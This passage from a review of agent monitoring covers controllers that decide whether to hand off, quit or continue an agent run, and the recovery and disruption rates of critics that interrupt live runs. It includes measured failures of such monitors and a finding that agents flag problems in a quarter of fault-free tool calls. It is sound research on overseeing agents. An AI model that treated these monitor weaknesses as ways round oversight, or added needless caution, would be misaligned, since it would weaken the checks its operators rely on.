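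The methods are harder to apply to agents because of the data they need. Mozannar and Sontag assume a record of the expert's decision on each training case, which a radiologist can provide at any time by reading a stored X-ray. A handoff from an agent happens mid-run and changes the customer database or the room the agent is working in, so someone has to carry it out to learn the outcome.

### Uplift modelling

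Marketing departments have this data problem too. A company that emails a customer can see whether she renews her contract, but not whether she would have renewed without the email. Gutierrez and Gérardy (2016), in *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling*, define the effect of an action on person i as

τ_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

where Y_i(1) is the outcome with the action and Y_i(0) the outcome without it. Only one of the two ever happens. Uplift models therefore estimate the average effect for people with similar characteristics, which is the counterpart of estimating the intervention advantage for similar prefixes.

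Ordinary records can give the wrong answer about whether intervening helps. If the shop's employees take over only the most difficult refunds, those refunds may fail more often than the ones left to the agent, even if every handoff helps. Comparing the two groups gives the true effect only if, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, which cases get the intervention is unrelated to how they would turn out with or without it. Companies usually ensure this by randomly choosing which customers get the intervention.

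The review also describes "sleeping dogs", customers who leave because the company contacted them and would otherwise have stayed. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a field experiment in which a campaign meant to keep customers by recommending a different plan raised the share of targeted customers who left to 10%. The researchers suggest that the campaign made people more willing to switch and drew their attention to their past usage. An agent that was about to choose the right record may similarly switch to a wrong one after a warning.

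Companies traditionally aim retention offers at the customers most likely to leave, which is like intervening on an agent because its failure score is high. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) showed that offers prevent more departures when they go to the customers most likely to respond.

### Running every action from the same state

Software can sometimes return to an earlier state and try a different action, whereas a company that has emailed a customer can't go back and see what would have happened without the email. Zhang and colleagues use this ability in a method they call prefix branching. They record an agent's run, choose a point in it, and replay the steps up to that point (the prefix), keeping the replay only if every step matches the original. From there they try each available action separately and record its utility. The controller learns from these results, but in use it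 sees only the prefix and must choose one action without trying the others.

Most of the experiments use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks where the agent types commands to open, take, heat or clean things. The agents are two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The intervention hands the task to a planning program built into the simulator, which runs until it completes the task or reaches the 20-step limit. Success scores 1, failure scores -1, and quitting scores 0. The handoff subtracts 0.05, and every step subtracts 0.01.

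The team repeated the experiment 26 times, varying the model and the random seed. In total they tested 568 prefixes from 84 tasks that the controllers had not seen in training. They graded each controller by its regret, the average difference in utility between the best branch and the one it chose.

When a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of only 0.06 triggered the interventions, regret was 0.506. A controller that made a separate prediction for each action directly from the prefix features had a regret of 0.110. Poorly chosen thresholds explain part of this difference. Choosing the thresholds using the test results, which no real system could do, lowered the failure predictor's regret to 0.275. A single score trained on the results of interventions did better, at 0.229, without using the test results to set its thresholds.

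These controllers differ in several ways, so the team ran a comparison that changed only what the predictor learned to predict. Every version used the same 26 features of the prefix, such as the step number, the type of action and the agent's stated confidence. The single-score versions also shared the same kind of statistical model and the same procedure for choosing two thresholds. The team repeated the test on a second set of runs, using six evenly spaced prefixes per run, mostly from the middle.

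| What the predictor learned | Regret, main set | Regret, evenly spaced prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the intervention succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of the intervention | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of the intervention | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both utilities, as two separate scores | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Training the monitor to predict the intervention's utility rather than failure reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 0.340 to 0.501. This is strong evidence that the original training target caused most of the regret in this environment.

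The advantage was a worse target than the intervention's own utility because it doesn't settle the decision when the controller can also quit. The advantage is about −0.05, the penalty for the handoff, both when the agent and the expert are sure to fail and when both are sure to succeed. The controller should quit in the first case and continue in the second. The intervention's utility distinguishes the two cases, because if even the expert fails, the task is probably lost.

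This shortcut depends on a capable expert. Zhang and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the expert's commands with random ones, and every target based on the intervention still outperformed the failure label. When they cut the expert off after two or three steps, only the pair of utilities did better than the failure label. The single scores did worse on average, although the uncertainty was large. Each version had only six repetitions, but the result favours estimating both utilities when an intervention is weak or short.

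### High risk and opposite decisions

Cases like A and B were common. Among ALFWorld prefixes with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, the best action was to intervene in 46% and to quit in 48%. Both kinds occurred throughout the range, so no risk cutoff could separate them.

The team also tried two ways of recalibrating the scores, and neither improved the decisions. Platt scaling, which passes scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 after the team chose new thresholds. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function and so gives some different scores the same value, raised the regret of the failure score from 0.358 to 0.462.

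All of these results use the simulator's own planner as the expert. Zhang and colleagues chose it so that a poor intervention would not hide the differences between scores, but few real agents have such a reliable expert to call on. They have not repeated the comparison of training targets with a realistic handoff.

### A test with a real handoff

The team tested complete controllers on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with a real handoff to GPT-5.4. It had trained the controllers on branches that used the same handoff and frozen them before the test. After each step, the controller could let the small agent continue, hand the rest of the task to GPT-5.4, or quit.

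| Policy | Tasks handed off | Success | Failure | Quit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Hand off or quit by failure score | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Controller using prefix features | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

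The controller using prefix features handed off less often than the one using the failure score and succeeded more often. Its average utility was 0.166 higher (95% interval 0.153 to 0.176), and it had higher utility in all six repetitions. Almost all of the improvement came from better outcomes. Fewer handoffs added less than 0.01 to utility per task, and slightly longer runs offset that gain.

A policy that gives up at the first decision loses 0.010 per task. The best controller beat that policy by only 0.030 per task, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the difference. The failure score did worse than giving up at the first decision.

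This margin depends heavily on the penalty for failure. If the penalty had been 1.11 instead of 1, the controller's decisions would have been worth no more than quitting at once. With no penalty, the same decisions would have been worth 0.29. These figures only show how sensitive the result is, because a controller trained for a different penalty would choose differently. A shop considering the method would need to decide how bad a wrong refund is compared with no refund before it could judge the controller.

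The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better moments to quit and how much from choosing better tasks to hand over. To find out, the team proposes testing a controller that can only continue or quit, and giving every policy the same number of handoffs.

### Where the choice of score matters less

The advantage of the richer controller was much smaller outside ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the intervention carried out the next three correct actions and then returned control to the agent. On GSM8K (school maths problems) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), the same small model worked out its answer again using a tool.

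| Benchmark | Regret with failure score | Regret with prefix features | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.506 | 0.110 | 0.396 (0.310 to 0.488) |
| ScienceWorld | 0.245 | 0.169 | 0.076 (0.030 to 0.130) |
| GSM8K | 0.423 | 0.394 | 0.029 (0.006 to 0.053) |
| HotpotQA | 0.436 | 0.417 | 0.019 (−0.020 to 0.061) |

A small reduction could mean that the failure score already leads to the right decisions, or that the intervention is too weak for it to matter when it is used. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second attempt at each question with a correct answer and retrained the controllers. On GSM8K the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the original intervention was too weak. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, so the failure score may have been adequate there.

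The test can't settle the question because when an intervention always works, the true failure probability is enough to decide when to use it. Any remaining gain must come from how well each controller estimates that probability and acts on it, not from information that a perfect failure score would lack.

In ALFWorld, asking the same model to reflect or make a new plan was also a weak intervention. In a pilot with eight prefixes, the best of these prompts completed the task three times but did better than continuing only once. Every controller trained on this data learned to quit. Eight prefixes are far too few to measure a success rate, but the result gives developers a reason to check whether the intervention works before improving the monitor.

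### The cost of the training data

Running both the continuation and the intervention took about twice as long as running the continuation alone, but the finished controller needs only 1.4 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor. In a separate ALFWorld experiment with four actions, the researchers ran only the quarter of extra branches where the predictions were most uncertain and kept 92% of the improvement. Chance affects the outcome, but most branches ran only once. When the researchers ran both actions five times from 72 ALFWorld prefixes, the best action changed for three of the prefixes.

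A controller trained on runs by one small model also worked about as well on runs by the other, though the two models are similar in size and did the same tasks.

The harder requirement is an environment that can return to an earlier state. ALFWorld can do so exactly, but a shop cannot send a real refund, record the result and then go back to try a handoff instead. It would need a copy of its database and a simulated bank, and the measured advantages would be only as accurate as the simulation. Without a simulation, the shop could assign interventions at random in real runs and estimate their average effect in similar cases.

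## How often do interventions rescue failing runs, and how often do they break sound ones?

A developer who can't restore a run to an earlier state can still run the same tasks with and without an intervention and compare the results. Vasudev and colleagues did this with a critic, a small language model that predicts whether an agent's next action will lead to failure. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on recorded runs, but when they let it interrupt live runs, one agent's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 64% to 38%.

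### Counting rescued and broken runs

In one batch of 100 HotPotQA questions, the small open model Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own and 54 when the critic could interrupt it. The outcome changed on 18 questions, 11 from correct to incorrect and 7 from incorrect to correct.

| | Succeeds with the intervention | Fails with the intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds alone | 47 | 11 | 58 |
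| Fails alone | 7 | 35 | 42 |

The failure rate p is the share of runs that fail without the intervention, which is 0.42 in this batch. The recovery rate r is the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues, 7/42 or 0.17. The disruption rate d is the share of sound runs that it breaks, 11/58 or 0.19. Out of all runs, a share p·r goes from failure to success and a share (1 − p)·d goes from success to failure, so

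change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

For this batch that is 0.07 − 0.11, or −0.04. The intervention helps when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p gives p(r + d) > d, so the failure rate has to be above

p* = d/(r + d)

With these rates, p* is 0.53, which is higher than the agent's failure rate of 42%. The rule applies to deciding whether to turn an intervention on or off for a whole set of tasks. Deciding whether to intervene in a single state requires the intervention advantage.

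In a pilot of 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, Vasudev and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 0.89, a recovery rate of 0.12 and a disruption rate of 0.56. At these rates, the intervention would raise the success rate even though it breaks more than half of the sound runs, because so few runs are sound. In 1,000 tasks, it would rescue about 107 of the 890 failing runs and break about 62 of the 110 sound ones, for a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82.

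The paper sometimes uses "d/r below 1" to compare numbers of runs rather than rates. On ALFWorld, the intervention breaks 0.58 runs for each one it rescues, but the ratio of the break rate to the rescue rate is 4.7. A ratio of rates below 1 would be a much stronger claim, because it would mean that the threshold is below one half.

The formula is exact for the tasks on which r and d were measured. For other tasks it gives a prediction, which will be wrong if r and d change with task difficulty. A high failure rate doesn't make an intervention useful if the intervention can't rescue the failures. Vasudev and colleagues tested this on software bugs that Qwen had to fix in a single attempt, without running any code. Qwen failed 90% of the time, and neither of their interventions improved on that, though with 30 bugs and three repetitions they could only have detected a large effect.

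### Two interventions, three agents

The critic has 0.6 billion parameters and scores each action before the run continues. If the predicted chance of failure is above 0.6, the harness intervenes in one of two ways, neither of which tells the agent what is wrong. ROLLBACK discards the flagged action and lets the agent try again. APPEND leaves the action in place and adds a message saying that the critic predicts failure and the agent should reconsider.

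The agents were Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, run in smolagents, an open-source harness. The team ran each agent three times on 100 HotPotQA questions and 30 questions from GAIA, a set of research questions for assistants with tools. They also ran two of the agents three times on 202 ALFWorld tasks. The table shows success rates with a calibrated critic, with the change from no intervention in brackets.

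| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | ROLLBACK | APPEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen | 57.0% | 54.7% (−2.3) | 49.7% (−7.3) |
| HotPotQA | GLM | 70.3% | 68.7% (−1.6) | 66.7% (−3.6) |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax | 64.0% | 38.0% (−26.0) | 36.7% (−27.3) |
| GAIA | Qwen | 18.9% | 12.2% (−6.7) | 10.0% (−8.9) |
| GAIA | GLM | 34.4% | 27.8% (−6.6) | 31.1% (−3.3) |
| GAIA | MiniMax | 46.7% | 16.7% (−30.0) | 14.4% (−32.3) |
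| ALFWorld | Qwen | 5.8% | 6.9% (+1.1) | 7.8% (+2.0) |
| ALFWorld | GLM | 14.7% | 15.0% (+0.3) | not reported |

The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 5 points or more on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax's losses far exceed these thresholds, as does Qwen's loss from APPEND on HotPotQA. Most of the other changes are too small to be certain of individually, but all twelve changes on HotPotQA and GAIA are negative.

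The paper's headline gain on ALFWorld, 2.8 points, came from Qwen with APPEND and an uncalibrated critic. Vasudev and colleagues treat it only as evidence of the effect's direction. Calibrated ROLLBACK, which they recommend for pilots, gained 1.1 points for Qwen and 0.3 for GLM. The threshold rule therefore correctly predicted an improvement on ALFWorld, but the gains were smaller than the predicted 4.5 points.

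### Which interruptions did the harm

Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was below the 57% it reached alone at all six thresholds tested, not just at 0.6. It ranged from 43% to 54% across thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, with no clear pattern, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences.

They also replaced the critic with simple rules. All of these results are for ROLLBACK with Qwen on HotPotQA.

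| When the harness intervenes | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| When the critic's score is above 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic's score is above 0.7 | 54.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |

The critic did two points better than random interruption at the same rate, a difference too small for the experiment to detect. The advantage was small partly because the critic interrupted nearly everything. In the batch of 100 questions above, 78 runs had three or more interventions, but only 42 of the 100 would have failed without intervention, so at least 36 of the 78 were sound.

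The AUROC may also overstate the critic's ability, because a monitor can score well just by recognising hard tasks, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed. Vasudev and colleagues ran a small test that removes this advantage. They took questions that an agent had answered correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another, and picked the attempt with the lower failure score. That was the correct attempt for 7 of 11 questions with GLM and 2 of 8 with Qwen. The combined result, 9 of 19, is about what chance would give, though 19 questions are too few to be conclusive.

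Timing mattered more than the choice of runs. In every HotPotQA run that the intervention broke, the agent alone would have had the right answer by step 0 or 1. For example, Qwen immediately produced the right answer when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. The critic flagged the answer, so Qwen started a search. The critic flagged that too, and the run ended after 18 steps with no answer. Among MiniMax's HotPotQA runs, the share with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

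Allowing interventions only after step 5 did about as well as the best threshold, and Vasudev and colleagues recommend allowing none before step 2. But the same delay removed the gain on ALFWorld, where Qwen's success was 4.3% with late ROLLBACK and 5.8% with late APPEND, compared with 5.8% without intervention. A delay that suits questions with quick answers can be wrong for tasks that take many steps.

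A harness that reacts to every real mistake will often interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) followed 1,202 errors by agents operating a desktop computer and found that the agents corrected 659 (54.8%) without help. On tasks shared by all the tested models, recovery typically took two steps.

### What a perfect detector would gain

A perfect detector never interrupts a sound run, so the term (1 − p)·d is zero and the change in success is p·r. Better detection can't raise this gain, because the remaining failures are ones the intervention doesn't repair.

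Vasudev and colleagues estimated the most ROLLBACK could help by counting its effect only on runs that had failed without it, which assumes perfect knowledge of which runs would fail. Under that assumption, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA would have risen from 57.0% to 64.7%. Since 43% of its runs failed, ROLLBACK could rescue 7.7/43, or about 18%, of the failures. They made the same estimate for choosing the better of two finished runs, again assuming perfect knowledge of which one was right.

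| Agent | Fails alone | Gain from perfectly targeted ROLLBACK | Share of failures rescued | Gain from a perfect choice between two runs | Share of failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 43.0% | 7.7 | 18% | 11.0 | 26% |
| GLM | 29.7% | 4.7 | 16% | 6.7 | 23% |
| MiniMax | 36.0% | 4.0 | 11% | 11.0 | 31% |

The paper reports a gain of 11 to 17 points from choosing between runs in its text, but 6.7 to 11.0 points in its tables. For targeted ROLLBACK, it reports gains of 3 to 8 points in one part of the text, 4 to 8 in another, and 4.0 to 7.7 in the tables.

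Vasudev and colleagues call the gap between the two ceilings a "disruption tax" and put it at 6 to 11 points, but in the tables it is 2 to 7 points. The gap means a complete second attempt succeeds more often than a run that the harness has rolled back. Disruption can't be the cause, because perfectly targeted ROLLBACK leaves every sound run alone.

Rescues alone would have raised Qwen's success rate by 7.7 points, but the rate fell by 2.3, so the sound runs that ROLLBACK broke lowered it by 10.0 points, or 18% of the runs Qwen would have got right. The same calculation gives 9% for GLM and 47% for MiniMax. The paper also gives pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA, in which rescued runs outnumber broken ones for Qwen (66 to 31) and GLM (58 to 13). Those counts would imply that success rose, but the results for both benchmarks show no rise.

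Some of the rescued and broken runs would have changed outcome without an intervention. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared two sets of first attempts by the same model at the most predictable sampling setting. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. If the pairs in the table above are ordinary attempts, about 19% of Qwen's successes and 10% of GLM's would fail on a second try. Those shares are close to the disruption rates of 18% and 9%, so for these two agents ROLLBACK may have little effect beyond that of a second try. For MiniMax, 17% of successes would fail on a second try, far below its disruption rate of 47%, so the interruptions must have caused most of those failures.

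Random changes in outcome cancel out in the average success rate, but they inflate both r and d. A control run that replays everything and repairs nothing measures this inflation. In one test with such a control, *MASIF* (2026) found that replay alone rescued 1% of failing runs and a targeted repair rescued 42%, while 99% of sound runs stayed sound.

A reported recovery rate may not measure rescued tasks. *Wink* (2026) reports a 90.9% recovery rate for coding agents after a single intervention, but a language-model judge counted a run as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. Some of those runs may still have failed, and others may have needed no help, so the figure can't be used as a value for r.

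### Choosing among finished runs

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running the agent more than once and choosing among the results whenever d is larger than r. Picking a finished run at random gives the agent's average success rate, so a selector that does no better than chance adds the expense of extra runs but doesn't lower performance. Interrupting Qwen at random lowered its performance by 8 to 15 points.

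The ceilings assume a perfect selector, and real selectors fall well short. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare finished runs in pairs and score each on a 20-level scale. They averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each, because taking only the most likely score produced ties in about 27% of comparisons. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three runs by each of two other agents. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues.

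| Benchmark | Runs to choose from | Average run | Chosen run | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | One each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Three by MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Three by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% |

The selectors captured 6% to 38% of the possible gain. In the mixed set of three models, the best single model already solved 76.8%, so choosing among the three added only 1.4 points. In Zou and colleagues' tests, three runs and a selector cost 3.5 to 4.2 times as much as one run.

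Many tasks also can't be run to completion several times. Two complete runs of the shop's agent could send two refunds. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent on someone's own computer has no spare copies of that computer to work in.

Their alternative is to choose among actions instead of runs. At every turn the agent proposes four or eight actions, a second model picks one, and only that action takes effect. This improved accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 5–10%, though with only two proposals the results were about the same as without selection. The selecting models were better at these tasks than the agents, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge. Calling the second model at every turn also takes a lot of extra computation.

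Zou and colleagues reduced that expense by generating alternatives only when a model with 4 billion parameters gives the agent's proposed action a low score, which happened at fewer than 4% of steps. The success rate rose from 75.5% to 77.2% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 72.6% to 74.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The cost rose by 9% and 13% respectively, not counting the small model. Repeated runs varied by about a point, so these gains are modest.

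They are still informative, because MiniMax-M2.7 fails only about 25% of the time. By the threshold rule, an intervention can help an agent with that failure rate only if its disruption rate is less than about a third of its recovery rate. ROLLBACK's disruption rate was far above that limit on all three agents.

### Is the agent's response the limit?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the result of an intervention depends more on how the agent responds to correction than on how well the critic predicts failure. The best evidence is the difference between GLM and MiniMax, which the critic interrupted about equally often before calibration (2.50 and 2.78 times per task). With ROLLBACK, GLM's success rate on HotPotQA stayed at 70.3%, while MiniMax's fell by 26 points. A critic with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate than the small one, although this is only weak evidence about how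 a frontier model would perform as the critic.

Zou and colleagues found a similar result. Success stayed at about 76% when they chose among MiniMax-M2.7's proposed actions without telling it. Success dropped to 70% when they told the agent that a verifier would choose and asked it for varied proposals. The agent also switched from exploring the code to fixing it at different points in the run, and finished in fewer steps. They ran each setting through the benchmark only once.

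But Vasudev and colleagues' two interventions, ROLLBACK and APPEND, are crude. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) distinguishes a refresh, which fetches current information from the environment, from replanning, which asks the agent to think again with the information it already has. Both interventions are closer to replanning, so if the agent failed because it lacked a fact, warning it that it is probably wrong doesn't supply that fact.

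More specific corrections can work much better. *RIPPLE* (2026) resumed coding runs from identical points and changed only the critique given to the agent. Compared with no critique, a critique that identified the cause and a way forward raised recovery by 23.1 points, while a generic critique of the same length raised it by 2.2. A misleading critique lowered it by 14.2. APPEND's message resembles the generic critique, so one would expect it to have a low recovery rate.

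Vasudev and colleagues also tried a more detailed message, in which the agent's own model explained the flagged action. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without intervention. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. However, the model writing the explanation had also chosen the action, and its prompt began with a statement that the approach might be wrong. If the action was right, a more persuasive explanation would do more damage.

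An intervention can also be triggered only by evidence that something has gone wrong. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that returns error messages to the agent and allows up to three retries. In 96 comparisons across six benchmarks and four models, including GPT-5.6-sol, adding this feedback never lowered the score by five points or more. The harness doesn't interrupt runs that produce no errors, which protects most sound runs, but it also misses failures that produce no error, such as a refund to the wrong customer named Ana Ruiz.

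The agents were also weaker than current ones, and stronger models may cope better with interruptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents with user updates. Claude Opus succeeded on 70 tasks that it had failed without the interruption, compared with 27 to 35 for three open-weight models. These updates contain new information about the task, so this result doesn't show that Opus would handle a false alarm any better.

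Testing in only one harness is a further limit, because the harness contributed to the worst results. MiniMax ran out of steps in a harness that kept interrupting it, and a limit of one intervention per run might have prevented many of those failures. The recovery and disruption rates therefore depend on the combination of agent, intervention, harness and tasks. For the combinations that Vasudev and colleagues tested, a better critic would have gained at most eight points on HotPotQA. That ceiling doesn't apply to an intervention with a higher recovery rate.

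## Which failures can be repaired from outside the model?

ROLLBACK and APPEND gave the agent another try or a warning, but no new facts or better tools. Whether that is enough depends on why the run is failing. Another try may be all the agent needs if a payment service timed out, but it will keep failing if the order is in a database it can't search.

The table sorts failures by where they arise, with examples from the shop.

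| Where the failure arises | Example | A repair that can reach it | A repair that usually can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or environment | The payment service times out. | Retrying, or using another service | A warning to the agent |
| Harness | The harness cuts the order number off the customer's message. | Changing the harness | Restarting the run |
| Missing information | Only the partner site has the order. | Giving the agent the record | Asking the agent to think again |
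| Plan | The agent decides to match customers by name alone. | Going back to before the decision, with a reason to choose differently | Going back to a point after the decision |
| Model ability | The model can't follow the shop's rules for splitting a refund across orders. | A stronger model | Retrying |

A failure can belong in more than one row. If a model doesn't know a fact, a developer can supply the fact or switch to a model that knows it.

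### Tool faults

Retrying works when a tool fault is temporary, but the agent first has to react to it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, such as travel booking and share trading. Software between the agent and its tools introduced one fault per run, which could be a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. Only the wrong value came without an error message.

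Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values may be ordinary caution. Another language model judged whether the agent had noticed a problem, and it agreed with a human coder in 86% of the cases both reviewed.

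Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed a fault and 55.7% of the runs where they didn't, but this comparison mixes different types of fault. Wrong values were the hardest to notice, but they rarely changed how the run ended. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also accounted for which model was running, the ratio fell to 1.29, which could be due to chance.

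Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the simulated system in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with timeouts, renamed parameters or wrong values matched a fault-free run about 60% of the time, so these faults did little measurable damage. The measure also misses some harm, because an agent can read a wrong balance and report it to a customer without changing the database.

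Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. Kraishan attributes this to retries being unable to bring back a lost tool, but also writes that each fault occurs once and later calls behave normally. If that includes missing tools, some agents may have given up on a tool that would have worked on the next call.

Reasoning models recovered about as often as ordinary models from the same families. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. For one pair of models, Kraishan also added an instruction to check every tool result, but it had no measurable effect.

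### What error messages can repair

Jin and colleagues tested error messages and retries on SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase from a given passage. These raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 36.6% to 78.6%, almost entirely by correcting the format of its answers. About 95% of the model's responses contained the right phrase with or without the feedback, but many lacked the tags that mark the final answer, and the harness prompted the model again until it included them.

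Feedback rescued 23.4% of failures (327 of 1,397) when the logs showed that the model had received the error, that the error pointed to an action the model was allowed to take, and that the model could fix the problem without starting over. The rate was 9.5% (1,009 of 10,592) where the logs showed no visible failure.

This difference is weaker evidence than it appears. One benchmark, whose questions require searching Wikipedia, supplied 85% of the failures in the first group. Feedback corrected 27.1% of those failures, but only 2 of 149 on spreadsheet tasks and none of 12 on SQuAD. The logs also omitted many error signals. They recorded only those 12 SQuAD failures as meeting the conditions, while a separate reading of Qwen's runs found some signal of an error in 798.

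That second reading allows a comparison within each benchmark, which is better evidence. The team classified each failed run from its transcript, without looking at what happened when feedback was available.

| Benchmark | Rescued when the run had an error signal | Rescued when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 76.9% | 1.3% |
| HotpotQA, passages supplied | 63.5% | 1.8% |
| HotpotQA, with Wikipedia search | 24.2% | 1.5% |
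| Spreadsheet editing | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Following set procedures | 4.0% | 10.6% |

On the three question-answering benchmarks, feedback repaired almost no failures unless there was an error to report. Having an error to report made little difference on spreadsheets, and the result for set procedures is based on only 25 failures with an error to report.

A visible error can still be hard to repair. In a set of programming tasks, the harness showed Qwen an error in 70–76% of runs, but the model repaired at most 2% of them, because the test results showed that the code was wrong but not what to change. On spreadsheet tasks, Qwen fixed about two thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about one in five of those runs ended with a correct workbook.

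Some wrong actions raise no error. In one of the set procedures, the agent makes a payment although a required condition hasn't been met, and the payment goes through, so the harness has no error to return. Written instructions that included the missing check raised Qwen's success on this benchmark by 13.3 points, even in a harness that already returned errors. The shop's identity check before every refund works the same way. Jin and colleagues always combined error messages with retries, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

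### When the harness is at fault

A harness can also cause the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found an example in a public collection of failed runs by systems of several language-model agents. In 26 of the 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the coordinating agent, and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators blamed another agent for 21 of these 25 failures, usually the one browsing the web.

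A developer who trusted those labels might spend weeks improving the web browser agent. Making the harness report the crash or retry the call would be a more direct repair, though a retry helps only if the filter lets the next call through. The count comes from a text search of the raw logs, so it doesn't depend on judging what caused each failure.

Instructions from the harness can do similar damage. Jin and colleagues optimised a set of written instructions for Qwen, then gave it to GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model. On HotpotQA with the passages supplied, GPT-5.6-sol's score fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. A correct answer still appeared in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% without the instructions, but the instructions led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts.

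Error feedback left the score at 12.2% because the answer field was filled in and the harness detected no formatting error. Asking the model to revise its answer didn't help either. Removing the instructions repairs this failure.

### Missing knowledge or a weak model?

Jin and colleagues classified Qwen's failures by cause and tried several repairs on each. The table shows the average score after each repair. "More budget" means higher limits on text, steps and time, and the stronger model is GPT-5.6-sol.

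| Cause of failure | Failures | Plain rerun | Written instructions | Error feedback | More budget | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure not followed | 53 | 9.4% | 20.8% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 37.7% |
| Faulty execution or answer format | 428 | 4.3% | 18.4% | 33.5% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Lack of ability | 267 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 65.5% |

The stronger model did best in every row, but using it means replacing the agent. Among repairs that keep the same model, error feedback was clearly the best for execution and format failures. Of these repairs, written instructions scored highest for procedural failures, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 53 cases in one benchmark.

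Restarting did poorly in the plain reruns, but these may understate how well it can work, because the team ran the models at the most predictable sampling setting. At an ordinary setting, a second attempt would differ more from the first.

The last row appears to show that only a better model can fix a lack of ability. The team set the labels before looking at the repair results, so it did not define "lack of ability" circularly as any failure that only a better model could fix. A simple rule labelled wrong answers as missing knowledge and refusals as abstention, and both counted as "lack of ability". A separate model, GPT-6-sol, gave the same label about 90% of the time.

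The class is still much narrower than its name suggests. All 267 failures come from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with no source material, and the rule put almost every SimpleQA failure into this class. The 65.5% is therefore close to GPT-5.6-sol's score on the whole benchmark, 67.8%. It reflects the stronger model's better factual recall and is not evidence about failures of reasoning or planning.

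Supplying source text was another possible repair, besides using the stronger model. In a separate experiment on 300 SimpleQA questions, Jin and colleagues gave Qwen relevant passages from the web pages that the benchmark cites as sources.

| What Qwen was given | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 5.0% | 263 |
| Facts from its own training questions | 6.3% | 251 |
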